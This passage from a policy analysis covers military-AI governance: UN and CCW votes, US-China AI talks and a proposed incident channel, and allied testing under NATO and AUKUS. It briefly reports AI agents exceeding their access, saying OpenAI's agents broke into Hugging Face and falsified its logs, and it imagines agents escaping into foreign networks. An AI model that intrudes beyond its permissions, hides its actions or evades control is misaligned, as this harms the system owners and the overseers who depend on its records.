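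Russia cast the same vote for almost the opposite reason, since it disputed the principles themselves and Washington's explanation had not. Its delegate complained that the draft promoted an "exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use, with criteria unknown to the law of war. He or she also objected to the attention given to the REAIM summits and argued that AI in weapons could reduce errors. Iran, which abstained, disputed the principles too. It called the word "responsible" ambiguous and restrictive, and thought it premature to say that existing international law fully applies to AI. Belarus abstained because the draft left key concepts undefined.

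None of Washington's NATO or Asian treaty allies voted against the resolution or abstained, though a few may have missed the vote. That includes Poland and the Baltic states, which stayed off the A Coruña list two months later. Their apparent willingness to discuss military AI at the UN supports Afina's view that the more concrete content was the problem in A Coruña.

On nuclear weapons, Washington's closest allies voted with it. Britain and France joined the United States in opposing Mexico's General Assembly resolution, which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists China, India and Pakistan among the states that abstained, and Japan abstained in committee, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon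 Systems* (2025). France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) on that session's nuclear drafts, made on behalf of all three Western nuclear powers, shows that they were still coordinating on such matters.

These votes look strange because all three governments say that humans should control nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly even noted the American declaration with China and the French one with Britain in the resolution. One possible reason for the votes is that the resolution covers whole command systems, not just the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the three governments' joint promise of 2022 was nearly as broad.

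A likelier reason is the link to disarmament. Explaining its vote in favour, Zimbabwe (2025) presented human control as a stopgap until all nuclear weapons are gone. A government that intends to keep its arsenal has reason to vote against that framing even if it accepts human control. Similarly, India abstained in 2025, but News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that an Indian delegate told the First Committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control in December 2026, at a conference the nuclear powers did not attend.

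### Geneva and New York in 2026

The United States voted against the meeting held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 and did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes sessions on targeting software, including the Maven system that American forces had used that spring to help pick targets in Iran. Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to simple exchanges of information. Russia flatly opposed any binding measure, and participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful, so the meeting did not create the global regime that the United States may have feared.

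The United States did not soften its position. In September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). In the First Committee the following month, American diplomats said that the UN was not the right place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain, according to the news site PressAfrik. The American objection extends beyond military matters. In February, the United States had also voted against a UN scientific panel on the impacts and risks of AI, according to AP (2026).

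Autonomous weapons have a separate forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Experts from these countries had worked since 2024 on a draft that could form the basis for new rules. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on it. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The next day nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

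Governments agreed on a definition but not on a treaty. In early October Washington proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, while campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted the work done in one year. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that on 22 October 50 countries, including France, said it was urgent to establish human control over the use of force. A week later the Assembly's members voted 163 to 5 for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. China, which abstained, says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls calculated ambiguity.

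The convention's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled the same day. Russia blocked the agenda by insisting that observers speak only at the end, a demand no other state supported, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Several of Washington's main European allies openly disagreed with it over binding rules. The same report lists France, Germany and Italy among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating them. Belgium went further and joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that negotiations begin.

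WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the parties to the final agreement promised only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. Africanews estimates that around 100 countries had backed regulation and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Campaigners blame Russia most for the obstruction. Under the consensus rule, Russia could have blocked a treaty mandate alone, so it is hard to tell how much difference Washington's opposition made.

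### What Washington has rejected

Washington may refuse because it dislikes the forum, will not accept binding rules, or no longer believes in the principles. The consequences for allies depend heavily on which reason applies. If the problem is the forum, for example, they can hold the same conversation elsewhere.

The record from 2025 favours this reading. In explaining its vote, the United States called itself the "gold standard" for military AI and said its military was the first to issue a policy on autonomous weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. It also said it would welcome engagement outside the UN with other nations.

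The committee's votes on individual paragraphs support the same conclusion. Russia had complained that two paragraphs of the military-AI draft promoted the REAIM summits, but the transcript records no votes against either. A paragraph on responsible use drew two votes against, and Russia and Iran had both announced that they would oppose it. If those votes were theirs, the United States did not vote against this statement of the principles, though it voted against the resolution as a whole. It may have abstained, and an automatic transcript can contain errors, but a government hostile to the principles could easily have voted against the paragraph.

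The United States does still work with some UN bodies. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, have funded a centre on AI and security at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The institute's projects include drafting voluntary guidelines for industry. Washington also takes part in the conventional-weapons talks, and because those run on consensus, it must at least have let the September definition pass. The consensus rule gives the United States a veto that it lacks in the General Assembly, where a majority can outvote it. American diplomats seem to care less about whether the UN hosts a meeting than about whether others could use it to impose terms on them.

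The A Coruña summit is the main evidence against the explanation that Washington objected only to the forum. REAIM is not a UN process, its texts are voluntary, and two allies created it. In November 2025 Washington said it wanted to discuss military AI outside the UN. Three months later it declined to endorse the Pathways at A Coruña, although it had endorsed both earlier REAIM texts. The administration may have objected to the detail in the Pathways, which are more specific than the Blueprint, or to anything that looked like international governance of AI.

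Pentagon policy has also shifted. The October 2025 statement said the United States was integrating "secure and resilient" AI into its forces under Trump's AI Action Plan. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy kept the term "responsible AI" but changed its emphasis. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command.

The directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09, is the more important test, because American diplomats cited it at the UN as proof of good conduct. The White House's 90-day deadline for updating it fell in September. An update could tighten the reviews. But if it cut the requirements for testing or senior approval, the United States would have abandoned part of the principles without withdrawing from any declaration, and its allies would have endorsed a standard that the United States wrote but no longer met.

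The commitment to human control over nuclear use has survived best. The Trump administration has reaffirmed it, and Trump's November agreement with Xi is broader, which suggests that the administration does not reject the principles outright. Neither step required the United States to accept a UN text or any outside check.

Washington appears to have rejected UN authority over military AI and binding rules on autonomous weapons, while keeping the principles as national policy that it can rewrite. This is better for allies than open repudiation, but any text the United States would sign probably has to be voluntary, negotiated outside the General Assembly and no more demanding than what the Pentagon already does. Governments will have another chance to seek such a text in April 2027, when Kenya, which endorsed the Pathways, is due to host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi.

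## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States has made promises to China despite objecting to UN texts. American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI at five of their meetings since November 2023, and their officials discussed it in Geneva in 2024 and in New York in 2026. These talks have not produced a treaty. Most public information about them comes from announcements that each government wrote separately. The only public source for the promise about military decisions, made in Shenzhen, is an American official's television interview.

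### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised talks between their governments on the dangers of AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed convinced that the two countries needed a hotline for AI emergencies. The two governments took almost three years just to agree to set one up.

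US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, with a National Security Council official and the State Department's technology envoy leading the American side. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China sent the Foreign Ministry department that handles North America and Oceania rather than its arms-control department. That choice may have contributed to the delegation's response, because diplomats who manage the whole relationship with Washington had good reason to raise one of China's biggest grievances.

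That November in Lima, Biden and Xi reached the one concrete understanding of this period. According to the American readout, which Lonergan quotes, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the decision itself, so AI could still draft a list of strike options, for example. Some accounts, such as the Los Angeles Times's, wrongly describe it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The statement also doesn't define "control" or give either side a way to check on the other. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued it mainly as proof that the two governments could agree on anything about AI.

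The talks then lapsed. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue them but found it uninterested. The Asia Society gives more weight to staffing, arguing that the channel did not survive the change of administration because generalist diplomats and White House aides had run it without support from a technical agency. Sullivan's explanation fits later events better. The two governments agreed to resume talks once Washington became worried, although the Asia Society itself reports that neither had solved the staffing problem by mid-2026.

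### Beijing and Washington in 2026

The worry came from Mythos, an Anthropic model that many people in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Before Trump flew to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for discussing AI with China, like those the two countries already have in other sensitive areas. The official could not yet say what form it would take.

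Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society wrote about it weeks later. The subjects and the agencies in charge were still undecided. Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the Track II talks with Brookings. In September he complained that Beijing had yet to set out a public agenda, which left the Americans to propose many of the topics.

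Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handled the dialogue for the United States because it had grown out of the trade negotiations he was leading. Just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described these exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called them the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva.

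The two presidents sent opposite messages on the day of the summit. Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports that Xi, speaking later at the White House, called for AI to remain under human control and put it first among the subjects for discussion. The Americans had been the ones worrying about control in Geneva, so by September 2026 the two governments had roughly swapped positions, at least in their presidents' public statements.

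The summit produced a dialogue and agreements to open a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* attributes the news of the memorandum to China's Foreign Ministry, whose one-page statement gave few details. The reported announcement does not connect the memorandum with AI, but of the three outcomes it may matter most for military AI, because it concerns the people who would have to react to a stray drone.

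### Two accounts of Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The table compares what each side reported from Washington and Shenzhen. The American wording for Washington comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). For Shenzhen, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the account of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

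| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: talks | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange by November 2026 | They "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent misuse |
| Washington: human control | No statement reported | "AI must be kept under human control" |
| Washington: terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" |
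| Shenzhen | AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Bessent); "joint guardrails" to come (Trump) | The two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xi) |

The accounts of what happened in Washington are compatible, but saying that a country "can continue" a dialogue does not commit it to doing so. China has made little use of the new name for AI, "super intelligence". Trump said in November that Xi likes it, but the Chinese report from Shenzhen still uses "artificial intelligence".

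The claim that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on a rule for military AI rests on what Bessent told CNBC the next day, and he worded the rule in three ways that are hard to reconcile. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

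The three wordings set different rules. Suppose a general orders an offensive and sends out drones that choose their own targets. The third wording permits this, because a person launched the operation. The second probably forbids it, if the drones' strikes count as major actions. The first forbids it unless a supervisor watching a screen counts as "involved". All three would allow an officer to spend only twenty seconds approving a name on a machine-generated list, because being involved requires much less than being in control.

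Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, sees the same weakness. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Liao said that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Liao added that China's army wants AI because it speeds up decisions. Udinmwen points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough.

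Trump's own account was different again. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", which sounds like something they had yet to negotiate. He gave no details or timetable. (A three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin on the same trip produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks.)

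The Chinese account contains no military rule. It reports Xi saying what the two countries should do, and his phrase is broader and vaguer than Bessent's, since it covers chatbots as well as missiles. Bessent may still be right, because leaders say things in private that their officials leave out of a readout. But VOA found that no written statement after the talks mentioned the military understanding, and if China broke a promise that only an American has described, it could deny having made it.

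It is also unclear whether the dialogue session due by November took place. CBS News understood it to be a separate meeting on AI, while The Korea Times thought the White House probably meant the Shenzhen summit. About a week before that summit, Bessent said the work had begun. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

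The reports from Shenzhen mention no separate session on AI. Beijing publicised the first meeting of a new trade board, held by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Beijing would probably have announced a meeting on AI too, so either the leaders' hour together replaced the session or the session was delayed, and no text has appeared. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

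### What the incident channel might do

Nobody has publicly defined an "SI incident", and specialists who spoke to VOA in the autumn had different events in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson would include both deliberate attacks that use AI and research accidents, and would want both leaders to be told quickly of anything involving nuclear command.

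The choice of threshold determines how often the two governments would use the line. If an American agent broke into a Chinese platform and falsified its logs, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the incident would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's if nothing stopped working. Officials could receive too many trivial reports if the threshold were low, and might not communicate until the damage was done if it were high. Triolo also thinks both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, because neither can notify the other of an incident it doesn't know about.

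Lonergan classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control because it places no limits on either country. China could report that one of its AI agents had escaped and still continue developing it. The report would, however, give Washington more information when deciding whether the agent's intrusion was an attack. Bessent similarly said that the aim was to move from an "opaque" relationship to a more transparent one.

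The promises about human control fit the category less neatly. The Lima promise restricts conduct, as would the Shenzhen promise if Bessent's account is right, and in that respect they resemble arms control. But neither side can verify them, so each mostly learns what the other wants it to believe. The promises can still be useful if officers on both sides turn them into orders, though outsiders would have trouble finding out whether this had happened.

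*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a think tank paper by Godek and Elmgren published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes building a standing institution around the channel. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them.

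The new body would agree on definitions and categories of AI incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for each side to notify the other, and review incidents afterwards. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally gets into the network of a Chinese port. An official in Washington would use the definitions to decide whether this counts as an incident, and the procedures to find out whom to call. Without agreed definitions, the official would have to guess whether China expected a call. Later, the two sides would review what had gone wrong.

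A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, with technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists from both the military and civilian sides. For physical incidents involving military AI, such as a drone hitting a ship, Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels. This would fill a gap, because a channel negotiated by finance and trade officials might not handle a collision between warships.

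Regular meetings can be suspended, however, as China did with a series of military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Xiao suggests starting smaller, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and making the arrangement more formal as the dialogue matures.

The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, so a warning from one to the other could reach someone who understands it but cannot act on it, or someone who can act but does not understand it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows the most about testing advanced models but has no power over their release. Security agencies have more authority but know less about testing. In China, responsibility is spread across many ministries, and no body has a clear mandate to assess the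 most advanced systems.

### Which subjects look promising

In a survey published in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before the Washington summit, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked 13 people with experience of such talks what they thought could work. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety and Track II talks. Each rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks.

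Both groups broadly agreed that the topics were worth discussing, but they differed on what was achievable. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility. These were nuclear risk, on which the two countries had already reached agreement in Lima, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about almost every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were AI that helps people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, the risks from non-state groups, and renewed talks on nuclear risk.

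The findings are weak evidence because Kimmel had only thirteen respondents, all acquaintances or referrals, and the group with official experience included no Chinese officials. A few different respondents could change the exact rankings. The gap between the groups is more believable, because Track II participants mostly meet people who have chosen to talk, whereas the former officials had sat through dialogues that turned into exchanges of grievances. The officials may give that experience too much weight and underestimate how much alarm about AI has changed both governments since.

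*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024 from governments, companies and a few legal scholars. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or form of governance each one discussed. Two authors then independently rated the overlap between the two countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not formally measure how often they had agreed.

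The overlap on risks was strong for unreliable systems and for users' lack of information about how a system works. It was moderate for most other risks, including bias, poor cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak only for privacy. The two countries had less in common on what to do. They agreed strongly that AI can improve safety and that governments should consult companies and experts, but only moderately on testing models and weakly on rules for disclosing information. The weak agreement on disclosure is discouraging for an incident channel, which would depend on companies telling their governments what went wrong.

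The United States and China can share a concern about AI but treat it differently. Both worry about AI and dangerous chemicals, for instance, but the American documents address how much a model would help someone build a weapon, while one Chinese testing scheme classifies hazardous chemicals as prohibited content, alongside gambling and pornography. Models that evade human control also came up far more often in the American documents than in the Chinese ones, which fits what delegates heard in Geneva a month after the researchers gathered their material.

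The study is at best indirect evidence about military AI. Its documents mostly concern civilian systems, and many of the American passages come from a Biden executive order that has since been rescinded. Agreement that chatbots should be reliable is weak evidence of what either army will accept in a weapon. It does suggest that American and Chinese engineers could discuss malfunctions in terms both would recognise, which is roughly where Godek and Elmgren want to begin.

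### Whether talking to Beijing is worthwhile

Some specialists expected almost nothing from the Washington summit. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, contains forecasts they gave three days before it. Kevin Allison predicted a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks at best, because the two governments mean different things by "risk" and Beijing cares most about protecting the Communist Party. His forecast was close to what happened. James Lewis thought Xi would try to extract concessions from Trump while giving up little. Elly Rostoum saw little interest in cooperating on cybersecurity, where an earlier agreement not to hack each other had largely collapsed.

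A related objection is that talks favour China even if they fail. American hawks argue, in Kimmel's summary, that long negotiations delay changes to a status quo Beijing often likes, and that either side might want to look responsible without giving anything up. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that Chinese officials are as uninterested in the most advanced AI as they say. He thinks China lags because it lacks computing power, not because it chose another path. If so, proposals to slow the leader down would benefit China.

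Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States to think it can catch up. He is sceptical of grand bargains, but said that talks could help both governments understand the dangers of advanced AI and build some confidence.

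Beijing is also suspicious. Sullivan said that the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He is describing Chinese thinking as an American, but Chinese statements are consistent with his description. Xiao reports that China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism" after Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Kimmel cites an article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

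Xiao's own version is milder and more useful to a negotiator. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks but treats Chinese AI as a strategic threat and adds export controls, so Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres. Chinese ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead and the leaders evidently still talked about AI. The timing may have made Chinese officials less willing to put anything in writing.

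The case for talks is strongest on issues where neither country has to limit itself. Both would lose if one mistook an accident for an attack, regardless of which is ahead in AI. Emily Otto, writing in the same collection as Allison, thinks the two countries share an interest in keeping control of AI because either would frantically try to stop a system that began improving itself in a catastrophic direction. Kimmel responds to the hawks by proposing that the two governments leave export controls in the economic talks and discuss dangers that threaten both countries.

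The sceptics have a stronger case against the Shenzhen promise than against the channel. Restraint that no one can verify helps whichever side cheats, whereas the recipient of a false hotline message can check it against data from its own networks. Refusing to talk would also not make Chinese systems safer.

Still, to warn Beijing about a runaway American model, Washington would have to reveal something about what the model can do and where it has been. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". If American officials are as guarded in their incident reports, their messages may contain too little to reassure anyone.

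## Why the United States would need its allies

Hass and Kahl did not explain why Washington should work with allies while it talks to Beijing. A full case for doing so would rest on five premises:

1. Allies share the danger, because an incident between American and Chinese forces would probably happen near Japan, Taiwan, the Philippines or South Korea and could involve their forces too.
2. Allies fight alongside American forces, so differences in how they choose targets, test software or share data would hamper combined operations.
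3. Other governments control capabilities that matter, above all the British and French nuclear forces and the military AI that allied companies make.
4. A position that many states support carries more weight with Beijing and with undecided governments.
5. A new US administration will find it harder to drop a commitment that it shares with allies.

Even if all five are true, they could justify two very different policies. Washington could consult its allies, which means telling them what it plans to say to China, listening, and then deciding for itself. Or it could agree with them on a common framework, in which every government accepts the same rules. A common framework takes far more time and leaves Washington far less freedom to act, so it needs better reasons.

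### Incidents near allied territory

The United States has large bases in Japan and South Korea, and its ships and aircraft often meet Chinese ones around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. A collision between an American drone and a Chinese patrol ship would probably happen there. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), testimony to a congressional commission, describes several ways drones could start a crisis. Leaders might send them out more readily because no crew is at risk, the other side might see a drone's action as a provocation, or the drone might malfunction. AI could also help China attack American or allied command systems, and a commander who expects to lose contact with his missiles has a reason to fire them early.

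Stokes does not say where any of this would happen, and geography matters much less for cyber incidents. If an AI agent escaped from a data centre in Virginia into the network of a Chinese port, Japan would have no special role. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to seems designed mainly for such cases.

Allies need a role in preparing for crisis calls between Washington and Beijing, even though a call that prevents a war protects Tokyo whether or not Tokyo helped write the procedure. The call only works if the American official knows what happened. Suppose an autonomous Japanese vessel rams a Chinese ship and Beijing calls Washington to ask whether anyone ordered it. The American official has to find out from Tokyo, perhaps within minutes, and will lose time if the two governments have never settled who should answer.

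Encounters at sea might require a common rule. If the United States and China adopted Kahl's pledge that a human will authorise any use of weapons in peacetime, but Japan and the Philippines did not, a Chinese captain watching a drone approach at night would have to work out whose it was before relying on the pledge.

Taiwan is the most awkward case. It is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China, but it has no defence treaty with the United States, and China would treat Taiwan's signature on any international text as a provocation. The United States can brief Taiwan privately but could hardly include it in a framework that China is also expected to respect.

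Recent practice falls short even of consultation. Trump called Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, on his way home from the Beijing summit in May 2026. Zhang and Ma reported in the South China Morning Post that the summit had made traditional US allies anxious and that Tokyo was keen to learn what had happened. A call after the summit keeps an ally informed, but by then the ally can no longer influence the talks.

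### Armies that share software

Trump wants allies to contribute more to their common defence. In *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, published by Breaking Defense in November 2025, Stokes and two CNAS colleagues, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin, argue that this requires allies' AI to be compatible with America's. They want Washington to share AI models, write common technical standards, spread good testing practice and harmonise policies on AI in weapons. They also want it to loosen the American regulations that prevent technology sharing even with close allies, and to help those allies protect their systems from hacking and deception.

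The first AI trial under AUKUS, the partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, shows why testing rules matter. At Upavon in England in April 2023, the partners retrained AI models while drones were in the air and exchanged models between the three countries' aircraft, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). Suppose that in a war, a British model passes its tests in March, American engineers retrain it during a flight in April, and an Australian drone then uses it to identify vehicles. The British test results would no longer apply to the model on the Australian drone. Australia could accept an American assurance, use the model without one, or test it again, though it may not have time for a new test in combat.

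Targeting rules cause trouble late in the process, as in The Cove's example of the Australian commander who has ninety seconds to approve an ally's recommendation. Data rules cause trouble earlier, because if a country may not share the footage it used to train a model, its partners can't check whether that footage resembles the place where they want to use the model.

#### NATO

NATO has the most elaborate arrangements for dealing with such problems. Its 2021 strategy allowed for certification procedures at NATO level, national level or both. In October 2022 defence ministers created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the alliance's six principles into practice. The board first met in February 2023 and started work on a certification standard to help companies and institutions check that AI projects comply with international law and NATO's values. *NATO Starts Work on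 Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023) gave the end of 2023 as the deadline.

There is little sign that the board met it. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), updated in November, records the start of the work but no finished standard. McDermid, writing for the NATO Association of Canada, found that the alliance still lacked an overarching standard for monitoring whether military AI projects reduce bias. Even a finished standard would bind only NATO's own bodies. Under NATO's published terms for the board, member governments "may choose" to use its toolkits. The board still exists, and NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026) lists it as the focal point for responsible AI.

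Practical testing has made more progress. NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, and Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the new version turned some brief suggestions about testing into detailed instructions. NATO planned an alliance-wide system for testing and validating AI that would draw on the test centres of DIANA, its start-up accelerator, which had expanded its network to 182 centres in March 2024. In June 2025 Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden, but not the United States, signed a letter of intent to set up ranges for trying out new technology. The Latvian range began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026.

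The digital strategy that NATO (2026) published in January shows that members are willing to make technical standards compulsory. The strategy is only advice until a country joins the shared networks through which NATO consults and runs operations. It then becomes mandatory, so a government can't connect its forces to a NATO operation without meeting the standards. The strategy is much less strict about conduct. It calls for faster adoption of AI "with consideration for" the six principles, and its main indicators of progress include gains in effectiveness from AI but no measure of whether anyone follows the principles.

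#### AUKUS

AUKUS is smaller and more practical. Its Pillar I will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI. Most of the results below come from the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*.

| Date | Place | What the partners did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Upavon, England | Retrained AI models in flight and exchanged them between drones |
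| 2023 | Australia | Looked for weaknesses in robotic vehicles and their sensors |
| 2024 | United States | Ran AI tools from all three countries in sequence to detect targets |
| October 2024 | Jervis Bay, Australia, and the US coast | Controlled each other's uncrewed systems remotely across the Pacific |
| July 2025 | Australia | Used AI and autonomous systems against a mock amphibious landing, with simulated strikes; ran jointly developed AI on an Australian patrol aircraft to find submarines |
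| March 2026 | Salisbury Plain, England | Shared drone and sensor data in near real time through one command hub |

The second trial in the table, TORVICE, addressed safety most directly. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command quoted an American official who described "rigorous red teaming", in which a team attacks its own side's systems to find their weak points. In the 2024 trial, the output of one country's algorithm became the input of another's (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). An error in the first can therefore cause errors in the second, so testing each country's algorithm alone would not be enough.

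All these accounts come from governments that want the partnership to look successful. Australia's summary leaves out error rates and whose targeting rules applied in the simulated strikes. The trials are good evidence that the three countries can connect their systems, but not that they agree on how to use them.

AUKUS is still active. Hegseth and his Australian and British counterparts reaffirmed it in December 2025. On 30 May 2026 the three governments announced Pillar II's first "signature project", payloads and supporting systems for undersea drones, with first deliveries due in 2027. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore* lists strike among their purposes, so these drones could raise the questions about human judgment that the trials left open. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*,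 mentions criticism that Pillar II has moved more slowly than the submarine programme. The governments also promised to exempt more defence trade from export licences, which addresses one of the obstacles that Stokes, Scharre and Wallin had named.

#### The AI Partnership for Defense

The AI Partnership for Defense is a Pentagon forum where officials compare experience. Defense Daily's *JAIC Holds Virtual Forum with Allied Nations on Artificial Intelligence Principles* lists the 13 countries at its first meeting in September 2020: the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Sweden. The partnership later grew to 16 countries. Unlike NATO and AUKUS, it brings European countries together with Japan and South Korea.

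The forum's meetings covered data quality in June 2023, buying AI in April 2024 and the practice of responsible AI in October 2024. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), reported that the eleventh meeting, on 25 June 2025, was about moving from possible uses of AI to results. This focus does not by itself show that the Trump administration dropped ethics, because the April 2024 meeting under Biden also had a practical subject. None of these meetings appears to have produced a common rule, and the forum's main result is an exchange of advice.

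It is unclear whether the partnership still meets. The CDAO's news list showed no later meeting as of December 2025. The Pentagon also placed the office under the research and engineering chief in 2025, so it no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary of defense. Some analysts feared this would sideline the office's work, but Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) quotes one of the office's leaders as saying that the change has made it faster.

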